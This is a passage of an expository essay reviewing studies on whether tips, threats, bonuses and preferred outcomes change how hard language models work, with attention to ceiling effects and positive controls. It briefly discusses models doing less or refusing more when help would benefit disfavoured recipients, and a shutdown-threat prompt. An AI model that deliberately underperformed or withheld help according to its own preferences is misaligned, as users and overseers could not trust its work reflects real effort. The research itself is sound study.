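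An earlier experiment found a much larger response, equivalent to about three extra sliders over the same range of pay. In that experiment, pairs of participants competed for a prize whose size changed from round to round, whereas the Pittsburgh students each saw only one rate. People who see the prize change may guess that the experimenter expects them to react, so some of the larger response may have been an attempt to meet that expectation.

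One remedy is to give participants an alternative to working. Someone who has to sit in a laboratory for an hour gives up very little by working, so the cost of effort, c, in the previous section's equation is close to zero, and even tiny stakes justify working hard. Experimenters who offered a leisure activity or a paid alternative found stronger responses to pay. Recording how long people are willing to work, instead of how fast, can also help. In a set of experiments with paid workers, pay hardly affected output in a fixed period but strongly affected willingness to do extra work.

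A more exact remedy is to charge for effort. Gächter, Huang and Sefton, in *Combining “real effort” with induced effort costs*, introduced a task in which balls fall down a computer screen and the participant clicks a mouse to move a tray and catch them. Each catch earns money and each click costs money. If e clicks catch f(e) balls on average, a catch pays w and a click costs c, the participant earns

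w·f(e) − c·e

This is the maximiser's net gain from the previous section, with clicks in place of tokens. A participant who wants the most money stops clicking when f′(e), the number of extra balls from one more click, has fallen to c/w, the ratio of cost to pay. Because only this ratio matters, doubling both cost and pay should leave the number of clicks unchanged.

The experimenter chooses w and c and can estimate f from the results, and so can calculate how many clicks each rate of pay should produce. Gächter and colleagues report that these predictions were "remarkably accurate". A flat result is much more informative in this task than with sliders. If higher pay should produce 20 more clicks but the number doesn't rise, the experimenter can't attribute this to participants already working at full speed, provided they had time to click more. The drawback is that a charge per click tests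 whether people weigh small sums against each other, which may reveal little about how hard they would think when thinking is unpleasant.

### Effort that follows difficulty

A person who works no harder for more money on an easy task may still be able to work much harder. Motivational intensity theory, which the psychologists Jack Brehm and Elizabeth Self set out in 1989, predicts this. According to *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, a review of 25 years of research, the theory assumes that people avoid wasting effort rather than avoiding effort itself. They therefore exert as much effort as the task seems to need, and the importance of success determines only the most they would be willing to exert. If the task needs more than that, or looks impossible, they give up and their effort drops sharply.

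Suppose a person would put up to 4 units of effort into a task at low stakes and up to 8 at high stakes, and can't manage more than 10 whatever the stakes. The table gives the effort the theory predicts.

| Task | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Needs 2 units | 2 | 2 |
| Needs 6 units | 0 | 6 |
| Needs 12 units | 0 | 0 |
| Difficulty unclear | 4 | 8 |

On the easiest task, the person puts in the same effort and gets the same score at both levels of stakes because 2 units are enough. They haven't reached an effort ceiling, since they could put in five times as much. They also aren't indifferent to the stakes, since at high stakes they would work three times as hard on the second task as on the first. The Shanghai students may have been in this position, working as hard as the questions seemed to require and keeping some effort in reserve.

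The theory also predicts a different pattern from the maximiser's. In the earlier example, higher stakes added more and more tokens as questions got slower to solve. In this table, the effect of stakes appears suddenly, when the task becomes too demanding to be worth attempting at low stakes, and disappears when the task becomes impossible. An experimenter who tests only one easy and one very hard version could miss it. At difficulties between these two, the effect shows up as people giving up when stakes are low.

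The last row matters for open-ended work. *Effect of Brain Stimulation on Effort Is Task Dependent* explains that when people can't tell how hard a task is, or can choose the level themselves, only the importance of success guides their effort, so higher stakes should raise it directly. An instruction to write the best essay one can is closer to this case than a page of sums. If language models saved effort as people do, finding no effect of stakes on Zhou and Ackerman's essays would be harder to explain away than finding none on an easy test. But a model that loses nothing by writing more tokens has no obvious reason to save them.

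Some experiments support the theory. Researchers testing it often measure effort by changes in heart activity, which people can't easily fake. *Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on effort during a working-memory task* cites work by Richter and colleagues in which effort rose with difficulty and then fell when the task became extremely hard. *Clarity of task difficulty moderates the impact of the explicit achievement motive* supports the distinction between clear and unclear tasks for physical effort too. It used hand-grip tasks and found that the influence of people's desire to achieve depended on whether they knew how hard the task was.

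Other results fit the theory less well. In Kahneman's digit study, higher pay widened participants' pupils in the easier version, in which they added 0 to each digit. The difficulty of that task was fixed and obvious, so under the theory pay should have made no difference. The Nairobi students also spent longer on every kind of question when the bonus was large, even though each question had a fixed difficulty. The theory could explain the Nairobi result if the students didn't know how difficult the questions were, which is plausible given how confident they were in wrong answers.

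That defence can make the theory hard to falsify. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* calls the theory's predictions "easily falsifiable", but this is true only if researchers decide beforehand whether participants know how hard the task is. If they decide afterwards, they can explain a flat response by saying the difficulty was clear and a strong response by saying it was not. Asking participants to estimate the difficulty before they learn the stakes would prevent this.

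## Tests of incentives on language models and the ceilings in them

Researchers who pay people to do a task have to infer effort from response times, heart activity or pupil width. Effort should be easier to observe in a language model, because an experimenter can count its tokens. But several of the best-known tests of incentives on models compared only accuracy. The significance of their flat results depends on how hard the questions were and how much extra work the experimenters allowed the models to do.

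### Tips and threats on hard exam questions

Many people believe that language models do better when users offer them tips or threaten them, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said the same about threats. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested this belief on five models, using 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each question appeared either alone or with one of eight additions, such as a $1,000 tip for a correct answer, a trillion-dollar tip, a threat to kick a puppy, or a statement that the answer was very important to the user's career. Every model answered every question 25 times in each condition.

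Five of the 40 comparisons with the plain question were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond, and ten were on MMLU-Pro. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about two in 40. Some of the significant results were drops in accuracy caused by distraction. One prompt added an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials, and two Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of the question.

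The most notable gain, almost ten points, came when Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the engineering questions after reading a prompt that said it could earn $1 billion and desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. Its score without the prompt therefore can't have been much above 90%, which left some room to improve. But the prompt also called the model an expert and mentioned a predecessor who died for not checking its work, and either detail might have raised the score. The trillion-dollar tip included no such details and brought no comparable gain.

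A floor is a more plausible explanation for the GPQA results as a whole than a score ceiling. Many of the questions require specialist knowledge, and a model that lacks it may gain nothing from thinking for longer, like the Nairobi students who spent nine minutes on the mammogram question. A score ceiling is unlikely because people with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65% of the questions right, and skilled non-experts with full access to the web get 34%.

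Meincke and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results can't distinguish a model that ignored the tip from one that wrote a longer answer and still got it wrong. Four of the five models also had little scope for extra effort, because they can work harder only by making the visible answer longer. The fifth, o4-mini, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

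With an addition to the prompt, scores on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, and Meincke and colleagues conclude that such prompts have unpredictable effects. Much of this variation could be noise. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 answers to the same prompt will differ by at least 36 points about once in 65 tries, and GPQA Diamond alone has 198 questions.

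### A promised bonus on eight laboratory tasks

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight of the economists' real-effort tasks. One prompt told the model it would get no money for its performance, and another promised $0.50 for each correct answer. Two more prompts repeated these statements after telling the model it was a human participant, and a neutral prompt mentioned neither money nor humans. Each model did each task 20 times with each prompt.

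Average accuracy was 68.1% without the bonus and 68.6% with it. For models playing a human, it was 68.6% with or without the bonus, and with the neutral prompt it was 68.5%. Belotti and colleagues report some impossible p-values, greater than 1, but their estimates and standard errors are usable. These imply that the bonus's true effect is roughly between a loss of one percentage point and a gain of two.

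The averages for the separate tasks, with the neutral prompt, show how little of the test could have registered an improvement.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding two numbers in a grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Transcribing distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of symbols exactly | 37.0% |
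| Counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Solving a six-by-six Sudoku | 25.0% |

Suppose the bonus had closed a tenth of the gap to a perfect score on the first five tasks, as $25 did for the American students in the previous section, and had done nothing for the last three. The overall average would have risen by about half a point. Belotti and colleagues observed this difference, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could not have ruled out such an effect, though there is no good reason to think the bonus had it, since it made no difference to models playing a human.

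At least one model scored well above the floor on each of the last three tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time and copied 75% of the strings. Some combinations of model and task probably fell in the middle range where effort matters. With 20 answers per prompt, however, a model's accuracy would have to rise from 50% to about 90% for an experimenter to detect the change reliably. Most of the differences Belotti and colleagues found for single combinations were within ten percentage points, or two answers out of 20.

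The experimenters also restricted effort. They set adjustable reasoning to "high", limited each response to 2,048 tokens including the reasoning, and marked a response wrong if it exceeded this limit or took longer than two minutes. A model that reasoned longer about a Sudoku because of the bonus could therefore have run out of tokens and been marked wrong.

The token limit can't have mattered equally on every task. GPT-5.4 cost less than $0.25 for 20 attempts at an average task, and its output cost $15 per million tokens, so its answers averaged fewer than 850 output tokens, well under half the limit. The hardest tasks may have taken far more. Belotti and colleagues recorded token use to calculate these costs but did not report it separately for each prompt. Comparing token use across prompts could have revealed a response to incentives even on the addition task, where the score had no room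 to rise.

The bonus may also have been too small, as the $1.30 bonus in Nairobi apparently was. A promise of 50 cents that the experimenters never intended to pay is a weak test of whether a model would work harder for something it valued.

### Do language models always work at maximum effort?

Belotti and colleagues explain their flat result differently, arguing that language models have "no effort margin to adjust" because each query triggers a fixed computational process that the wording of the prompt doesn't change. On this view, models always exert the maximum effort that their architecture allows. If that were true, every stakes experiment on a language model would hit an effort ceiling, and none could reveal anything about the model's goals.

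The argument is roughly right about single tokens, since a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each one whatever the prompt is about. But the number of tokens varies, because the model keeps generating until it produces an end-of-response marker. An answer of 2,000 tokens takes about ten times as much computation as one of 200.

Models also use fewer tokens on easier problems, which they wouldn't do if they always worked at their maximum. Hu and Wang compared arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as whether there were two or three numbers to add. The two open models they tested used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Since the effort setting had little influence on token use, Hu and Wang infer that training fixes how a model distributes its effort across problems. This is consistent with a weaker version of Belotti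 and colleagues' claim, in which a model adjusts its effort to the problem but not to anything else in the prompt.

It isn't clear what maximum effort would be for an agent. Sun and colleagues found that agents with reasoning turned off could be slower and more expensive than at any other setting, because they took more steps.

The weaker claim also fails for at least some models. Nahum and colleagues placed a short message before each of 1,305 tasks and limited the answers to 1,000 tokens. The table shows GPT-4o's results with some of these messages. GPT-4o was also the judge.

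| Message before the task | Average tokens | Quality, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 5.8 |
| Encouragement | 532 | 5.7 |
| A promised reward of $1,000 | 461 | 5.5 |
| A threatened loss of money | 598 | 5.6 |
| A threatened punishment | 391 | 5.3 |
| The task is meaningless | 305 | 5.2 |

The tasks were the same in every row, so wording alone made the answers nearly twice as long under the threatened loss as in the last row. GPT-4o can't have been at its maximum length without a message, because the threatened loss added 17% more tokens. The extra length didn't raise GPT-4o's average rating, which fell with all ten messages that Nahum and colleagues tried, including the encouraging ones.

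These results are better evidence that effort is not fixed than that the models are sensitive to stakes. A longer answer may contain padding instead of extra work. The promised reward shortened GPT-4o's answers, while the threatened loss lengthened them but shortened Llama 3.1 8B's. A system that cared about the money would probably not do less when offered a reward. Some models may simply have been reacting to the tone of the message.

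The five models that Nahum and colleagues tested were all older ones that don't reason at length before answering. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) measured hidden reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of the two models that Hu and Wang tested. They gave it problems with exact answers, such as converting a number to another base or finding the day of the week for a date. They praised caution in one prompt and confident, concise answers in the other. The model wrote about 546 more characters of reasoning with the caution prompt, at both the medium and the high effort setting.

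At the medium setting, the model got 62.5% of the problems right whether the prompt praised caution or confidence. At the high setting, it got 79.2% right with praise for caution and 66.7% with praise for confidence. These scores were well below the ceiling, but Ahmed and colleagues ran only 24 problems in each condition, so the difference at the high setting is 19 correct answers against 16, which chance could easily produce. With praise for caution, confident wrong answers fell from eight to four and hedging became more common.

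This experiment did not quite test stakes, because its two prompts rewarded different styles of answer and neither made the result matter more. A model that hedges after reading praise for hedging may just be following an instruction. Still, the experiment shows that wording can lengthen a model's hidden reasoning. Newer models can also adjust their work. Zhou and Ackerman found that directly asking models to try hard improved their writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

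Belotti and colleagues also suggest that researchers could use their result to look for AI use in online experiments. Researchers would offer money for some tasks and not others, and suspect participants of using AI if their performance didn't change. This test would be unreliable on tasks that people do at full speed even without payment, such as the slider task.

### Preferred recipients and yes-or-no questions

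An experimenter can hold a model's effort nearly constant by switching off its reasoning and asking for a one-word answer. In the donation experiment from the first section, Slama and colleagues wanted to measure automatic responses, so they minimised reasoning as far as the providers allowed. They asked the models to answer questions from the BoolQ benchmark with "True" or "False" and no explanation.

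Slama and colleagues had each of five models rank 72 possible recipients of a donation, then measured the correlation between this ranking and the model's behaviour, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and 0 that they are unrelated. When a user asked which of two recipients to give money to, the correlation between the models' preferences and their advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. The correlation between preferences and accuracy on BoolQ was 0.64 for one model, 0.55 for another and close to zero for two more. The fifth model did slightly worse on BoolQ when a recipient it preferred stood to gain.

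Even the strongest of these relationships involved a tiny change in performance. The model the researchers call Model C answered 88.9% of the questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. Over the 9,427 questions in the larger of two sets, that was about 64 more correct answers. Slama and colleagues report differences of under one percentage point in favour of preferred recipients.

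The models' BoolQ scores for their most and least preferred recipients were all between 85% and 92%, about ten points short of perfect. Some of that gap probably wasn't headroom. When the researchers let the models decline to answer, some of the refusals described a question as ambiguous or impossible to answer from the passage, and trying harder wouldn't reliably fix those problems. With so little scope for reasoning, a large effect of any incentive would have been surprising.

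The small effects that did appear probably came from something other than effort. Slama and colleagues think the models learned associations in training that make a recipient's name slightly change which answer they give. So even a clear difference in accuracy between two incentives needn't show that a model worked harder for one of them.

The closest this study comes to a plain test of high stakes is the control condition in which the user needed the prize to support a family, but the researchers show its result only as a line on their graphs. On the smaller set of 3,270 questions, two models scored higher with a named recipient than with either the family prompt or the bare question. Two others scored about the same or slightly lower with a recipient. The appeal to the user's family therefore had no consistent advantage over an offer to donate the prize. Every recipient prompt described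 the prize as "really important" to the user, so the comparison between recipients did not test high stakes against low stakes.

The accuracy scores also did not capture refusals, which are one way to withhold help. If a model refused or gave an unclear answer, the researchers asked again, up to 100 times, and they worded the prompts to discourage refusals. In a separate run without that wording, Model C needed more attempts when the money would go to a recipient it ranked low, with a correlation of 0.69. Another model showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.54. The 90% ceiling on accuracy did not limit refusals, which showed larger differences than accuracy did.

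Slama and colleagues left much more room for effort in a second experiment, in which models worked as agents that could run commands, write programs and search the web. The agents attempted 53 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. Each model worked for its five most preferred and five least preferred recipients. No model solved significantly more tasks for the recipients it preferred.

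The researchers chose hacking challenges that were often solved in pilot runs, so a score ceiling is likely. Each model made 400 attempts for each group of recipients. If it solved 80% of the challenges, the smallest difference between two groups that could be reliably detected would be seven or eight points, even if the attempts were independent. That is about ten times the gap on BoolQ. Slama and colleagues warn that their agent experiments were too small to detect small effects. They compared how often the agents succeeded, so they would have missed cases where an agent searched longer when working for a preferred recipient but reached the same answer.

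### Risky choices with larger stakes

A ceiling on effort can't hide a response when a model only has to choose between two options that take equal work. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a sure sum of money or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The smallest gamble paid $5 or $15, and the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. By varying the sure sum, the researchers found how large it had to be for each model to choose it over the gamble.

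Four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes grew. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of the gamble's average value for certainty at the smallest stakes and 24% at the largest, where it was indifferent between the gamble and about $7.6 million for sure. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8%. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, valued the gambles within 4% of their average at every stake size.

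In a test of effort, an agent that wants as many dollars as possible on average should work harder as the stakes rise, if it has room to improve. Here, the same agent should switch at the gamble's average value whether that is $10 or $10 million, which produces a flat line. The two smaller models may therefore have been maximising expected money, or they may have done the arithmetic without caring about the money.

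The frontier models' caution shows that stakes can change a model's behaviour even when the money is imaginary. But Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying how people behave when more money is involved, or that training may have made them more careful when consequences are serious. Neither explanation implies that a model would spend more tokens on a Sudoku for $10 million.

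The researchers also replaced the dollars with points in a game and told the model what its points would determine, such as how many extra processors an AI would get or how much money a person would receive. Eight of nine models, all except GPT-5.6, changed their choices in response to at least one of these consequences. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the safe option. Models responded to different consequences. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to processors for itself or for another AI, but became more cautious when each point was worth $10 to a person. An experimenter who finds that a reward has no effect on effort could use choices like these to check whether the model responds to that reward in any setting.

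### What each study can exclude

| Study | Room for the score to rise | Room for effort to rise | What the result can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | Probably, but a floor is possible | Little in four of five models; not measured | Large, general gains in accuracy from tips and threats |
| Belotti and colleagues | Little on four tasks; some models near a floor on three | Restricted by the token limit; not compared | An average gain of much more than two points from a promised $0.50 |
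| Slama and colleagues, BoolQ | A few points at most | Almost none | Differences of more than about one point between recipients when models barely reason |
| Slama and colleagues, agents | Little on the hacking challenges | Yes; not compared | Only large differences between recipients |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Yes | Yes; reasoning grew longer | A fixed length of reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | No score | Not needed | That the four frontier models ignore imaginary stakes when they choose |

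## Checking that effort can be pushed up and down

Most of the studies in the previous section varied the incentive without first showing that anything could raise the model's score. An experimenter can check this with a positive control, a manipulation that should change the outcome if the experiment can detect a change. In a stakes experiment, the control can be an effort exhortation, which tells the model to try as hard as possible but leaves the stakes unchanged. If the exhortation improves the work and higher stakes don't, a ceiling is less likely to explain why raising the stakes had no visible effect.

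PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* sets out rules for studies that a psychology journal reviews before data collection. The checks it lists include positive controls and the absence of floor and ceiling effects. Omitting such checks without giving a reason is a common cause of early rejection.

A flat result means little if the effort setting didn't change the model's effort. Hu and Wang tested whether a higher effort setting would change how closely the length of a model's reasoning follows the time people take on the same problems. It made almost no difference. But on arithmetic the setting had barely changed the number of tokens, so the experiment had not really varied effort there.

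The check also has to be run on each model separately. On *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, raising the effort setting from low to high helped five of ten models and left four unchanged. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it repeated its reasoning and used up its 20 allowed steps.

### Finding tasks that models can do better

Zhou and Ackerman chose the tasks for their panda experiment by looking for ones on which a control prompt improved performance. In this prompt, they told the model that it was a world-class competitor for an international award and that its reputation was at risk, and asked for its absolute best effort. The prompt didn't raise scores on GPQA, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition or on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They then tried writing tasks and kept four on which the prompt helped: persuasive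 essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English.

Choosing tasks this way doesn't bias the answer about stakes, since the researchers selected for a response to exhortation, not to stakes, but it does limit the answer to tasks on which a prompt can improve the work. Zhou and Ackerman also tried their promises on LiveCodeBench, where models solved 57.7% of the problems for an outcome they preferred, 59.5% for one they didn't and 57.3% when nothing was promised. The exhortation hadn't raised scores on that benchmark either, so there is no evidence that any prompt could have, even though the scores look far from a ceiling.

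The seven models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each made thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes. The researchers used these choices to estimate four rankings for each model: animals to save, people to save by religion, people to save by country, and government policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the estimates. In GPT-5.4 mini's ranking of animals, saving 60 humans came first and saving one king cobra came last.

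In each pair of prompts, the preferred outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the dispreferred one from the bottom third. The prompts said that judges would see only the text, and told the model not to mention the competition in it. There were 75 pairs of texts for every combination of model, task and ranking, or 8,400 in total. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini compared the texts in each pair in both orders, and the majority decided the winner. Win rates exclude ties.

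To test the exhortation, both prompts promised to fund healthcare at a children's hospital, and one also told the model not to settle for adequate work and to use all the care and effort it could. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the text named first.

| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhortation against none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
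| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Preferred outcome against children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The exhortation brought a significant gain in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The three exceptions were all on translation, so for those three models a null result on translation lacks a working control. Preferred outcomes did not produce a significant gain over dispreferred ones in any of the 28 combinations.

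### The argument against a ceiling

The 51.2% alone could reflect a ceiling effect, because a model that did its best even to rescue a single cobra could do no better for an outcome it preferred.

Zhou and Ackerman therefore compared the texts for preferred outcomes with the children's hospital texts written without an exhortation. Texts written with the exhortation beat those hospital texts in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could write better than they did in the hospital texts. The texts for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of their comparisons, so they were about as good as the hospital texts. If they had already been the models' best work, they should have won about as often as the texts with the exhortation. The researchers gave the same answer to a reader who asked whether the models' quality was already saturated.

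But the hospital is itself a worthwhile cause, so this comparison has high stakes on both sides. It shows that the texts for preferred outcomes could have been better, but not that stakes have no effect. To test for an effect, Zhou and Ackerman compared preferred outcomes with a competition prompt that promised nothing. The win rate didn't rise with the value the model placed on the outcome, and even the promise to save 1,000 people brought no improvement.

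The exhortation result also helps show how small any effect of preferences is likely to be. The exhortation's win rate was 26.8 points above chance, while the 95% confidence interval for preferred against dispreferred outcomes has an upper limit of 53.6%, or 3.6 points above chance. The average effect of preferences was therefore probably less than a seventh as large. The judges may have missed subtler differences, though. They called a tie in 54% of these pairs, and the exhortation result shows only that they could recognise a large improvement.

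A satisficer with a fixed threshold would also produce these results. Telling it not to settle for adequate work would raise the threshold directly, but a promise to save pandas might not. The comparison is therefore evidence that the models were not at their limit, but it doesn't show whether they ignored the outcomes or had a standard that the outcomes didn't change.

### Better texts or longer ones

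The exhortation might have made the texts longer and more elaborate without making them better. Essays written with the exhortation were 17 words longer on average, grant abstracts 14 and incident reports 66, and all three used more rare words. The judges tended to prefer longer texts. Translations, where the original largely fixes the length, did not get comparably longer and also had the smallest gain, although they may have been harder to improve.

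*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested how language models rate padded answers, and found that Gemini and Llama judges favoured the longer version, a Claude judge favoured the shorter one and GPT-4o was almost neutral. The panel in the panda experiment had one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so one judge's preference for padding couldn't decide a comparison alone. However, those models were different from the ones in *Judging the Judges* and may have had different preferences.

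Zhou and Ackerman looked for improvements other than length. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare samples of the texts on task-specific points, without knowing which prompt had produced which text. After adjustment for length, the exhorted essays had deeper arguments, the incident reports had more concrete plans for preventing a repeat, and the translations read more fluently. These gains were 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations of the usual difference between two texts. This is reasonable evidence that the exhortation did more than add words, though a language model made these ratings too and may share the panel's preferences. A stronger check would use human readers, or incident reports with planted causes that a careful writer would find.

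The same measurements help show that the judges didn't miss a response to preferred outcomes. The researchers tracked 59 features of the texts and counted how many moved in the direction the panel liked. The exhortation moved 88% of them that way and the "world-class" label 66%, while preferred outcomes moved 53%, about what chance would produce. The closest thing to an exception was the grant abstracts, which were 4.7 words longer for preferred outcomes, a third of the increase from exhortation. Zhou and Ackerman report that no difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of features tested.

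### Instructions, motives and reasoning

Models are trained to follow instructions, so an exhortation can work even on a model that wants nothing. It can still serve as a control for a ceiling, which only requires that something can improve the work. But the model might take the exhortation as a request for a more ambitious kind of essay. A cook might likewise serve a guest a plain soup because it seemed the best answer to the request, then make a richer one when asked for the most impressive soup possible. Without the exhortation, the model could care a great deal about the pandas and still think its usual essay had the best chance of winning.

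The "world-class" label has a similar weakness. It improved essays in particular without changing the stakes or the instruction to work hard, probably because it indicates what kind of writing to imitate.

The main experiment also ran with reasoning switched off. The models couldn't plan or revise in private, so they had few ways to put in more effort besides writing a longer text. The exhortation still changed the quality of the text, which shows that quality had headroom. This result is much weaker evidence about effort, because a model that could respond to stakes only by checking its draft several times would have had no opportunity to do so.

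Zhou and Ackerman partly addressed this by repeating the essay task with reasoning switched on for all seven models. Preferred outcomes still brought no gain. They didn't report a matching exhortation test, which would be useful because exhortations can have very little effect on models that already reason at length. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tried several prompts that asked for more thorough reasoning on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. With the most effective prompt, originally written for DeepSeek V4, two open models produced about 14% more reasoning tokens and a third produced no more. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most.

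The harmful outcomes are a different sort of control, because they appear in the same place in the prompt as the pandas and contain no instruction about effort. After the researchers removed refusals, texts for harmful causes won 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no cause, and were shorter by 15 words for essays and 25 for incident reports. So what the prize would fund affected the models' writing.

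This answers the objection that the models overlooked the promise. It doesn't rule out a ceiling effect, since a model at its ceiling can still do worse. Doing worse may not reflect a preference about outcomes either. Developers train models to refuse to help with things like bioweapons, and a half-hearted essay could be a weaker form of refusal. Models get no similar training to write better essays when pandas would benefit.

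### Pushing effort down

An experimenter can ask a model to try harder in one condition, give it a reason to try less in another, and compare both with the unaltered prompt. This can show where the model's ordinary work lies between its worst and its best.

| Push up | Push down | What it suggests about a flat response to stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Better work | Worse work | There was room in both directions, so a ceiling is unlikely |
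| No change | Worse work | Ordinary work may already be near a ceiling |
| Better work | No change | There was room to improve, and the model resists doing less |
| No change | No change | The measure may be too coarse, or the prompts too weak |

Nahum and colleagues' results resemble the second row. They wrote eight messages meant to motivate a model, including encouragement, rewards and threats, and two meant to discourage it. One discouraging message called the task meaningless, and the other said it was probably too hard for the model and there was no point in trying. The previous section gave GPT-4o's results for some of these messages. The table below averages over all five models, with GPT-4o as the judge, and adds how motivated the models said they were before the task, out of 100.

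| Message | Reported motivation | Quality, from 1 to 7 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 5.41 | 541 |
| The model is in a competition | 84 | 5.39 | 534 |
| A promised reward of $1,000 | 82 | 5.22 | 523 |
| A threatened loss of money | 91 | 5.18 | 569 |
| A threatened punishment | 87 | 4.87 | 411 |
| There is no point in trying | 68 | 5.16 | 465 |
| The task is meaningless | 56 | 5.00 | 381 |

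Both discouraging messages lowered the quality rating in all five models, and lowered GPT-4o's separate rating of how much effort the answer showed. The motivating messages made models report more motivation but seldom improved their answers. Quality rose significantly in one of the 40 combinations of model and motivating message, when Gemini 2.0 Flash was told it was competing. Rated effort rose in five, four of them with Gemini. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) similarly found that adding a fixed emotional message to a prompt usually shifts average accuracy only slightly, and that the direction depends on the model and the task.

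A model that ordinarily works near the top of its curve should show this asymmetry. In the example from the second section, a system that spends 4,605 tokens on a question gets 94.1% right. Halving its tokens lowers its accuracy by 8.6 points, while adding the same number of tokens raises it by 0.9. An experimenter with a few hundred answers would probably detect the loss and miss the gain, and could wrongly conclude that the system responds only to discouragement. The average quality of 5.4 doesn't rule out this kind of ceiling, because GPT-4o was told to reserve a 7 for flawless answers, and a small, older model may not be able to write one. The limit of 1,000 tokens may also have held back Gemini, whose answers averaged 761 tokens without any message.

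A ceiling can't explain the whole table, however. Under a ceiling, rewards should leave quality unchanged, but the promise of $1,000 lowered it by 0.19 points, not much less than the 0.25 lost when the message said there was no point in trying. The threat of punishment lowered quality more than either discouraging message, mostly because Llama 3.1 8B's rating dropped from 5.3 to 3.8. For each of the other four models, one of the discouraging messages produced the lowest score. Almost any irrelevant message seems to have made the answers somewhat worse. The fairest baseline for a discouraging message would therefore be a neutral message of about the same length, and the asymmetry would be smaller against that baseline.

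### Obedience and distraction

A model could also do less after a discouraging message without any loss of motivation, because it takes the message as an instruction. Someone who says there is no point in trying hard probably doesn't want a long answer, and a helpful assistant would give a short one. *SEER* (2025), which is about making reasoning more concise, reports that a plain request to avoid unnecessary steps shortened the reasoning of most models tested, though often not by much.

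Obedience can produce the asymmetry even in a model with plenty of room to improve. A message telling the model not to bother implies that the user wants a brief answer. A promise of $1,000 doesn't specify what would make an answer better, so an obedient model has no instruction to follow. The exhortation in the panda experiment did ask for better work, and the models improved. It is therefore risky to compare a discouraging instruction with an encouraging incentive, because they differ in more than direction.

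Models don't always do worse when asked to, either. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when told to play a student of low ability. If a model's score stays high after such a request, that is therefore weak evidence that its effort is fixed.

Effort can fall even when a prompt contains neither a motive nor an instruction about effort. Rodionov and colleagues placed a long passage from Shakespeare's plays before each mathematics problem. The models noted that the passage was irrelevant, but they reasoned much less about the problem. The table shows average reasoning tokens and accuracy.

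| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for maximum effort | Shakespeare before the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 tokens, 74.5% | 28,755 tokens, 74.4% | 16,415 tokens, 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 tokens, 72.7% | 10,624 tokens, 73.8% | 6,252 tokens, 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 tokens, 73.8% | 27,525 tokens, 73.9% | 11,876 tokens, 64.0% |

Much of the lost reasoning was checking, though anyone who saw only the drop might have attributed it to boredom. In a related test with another model, Rodionov and colleagues deleted the last 64 tokens of its reasoning and let it continue. It finished within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with the problem alone, and 46% of the time after 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Models that work like this can reduce their effort a lot but gain little from a request for more, which fits the idea that their ordinary reasoning is already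 on the flat part of the curve.

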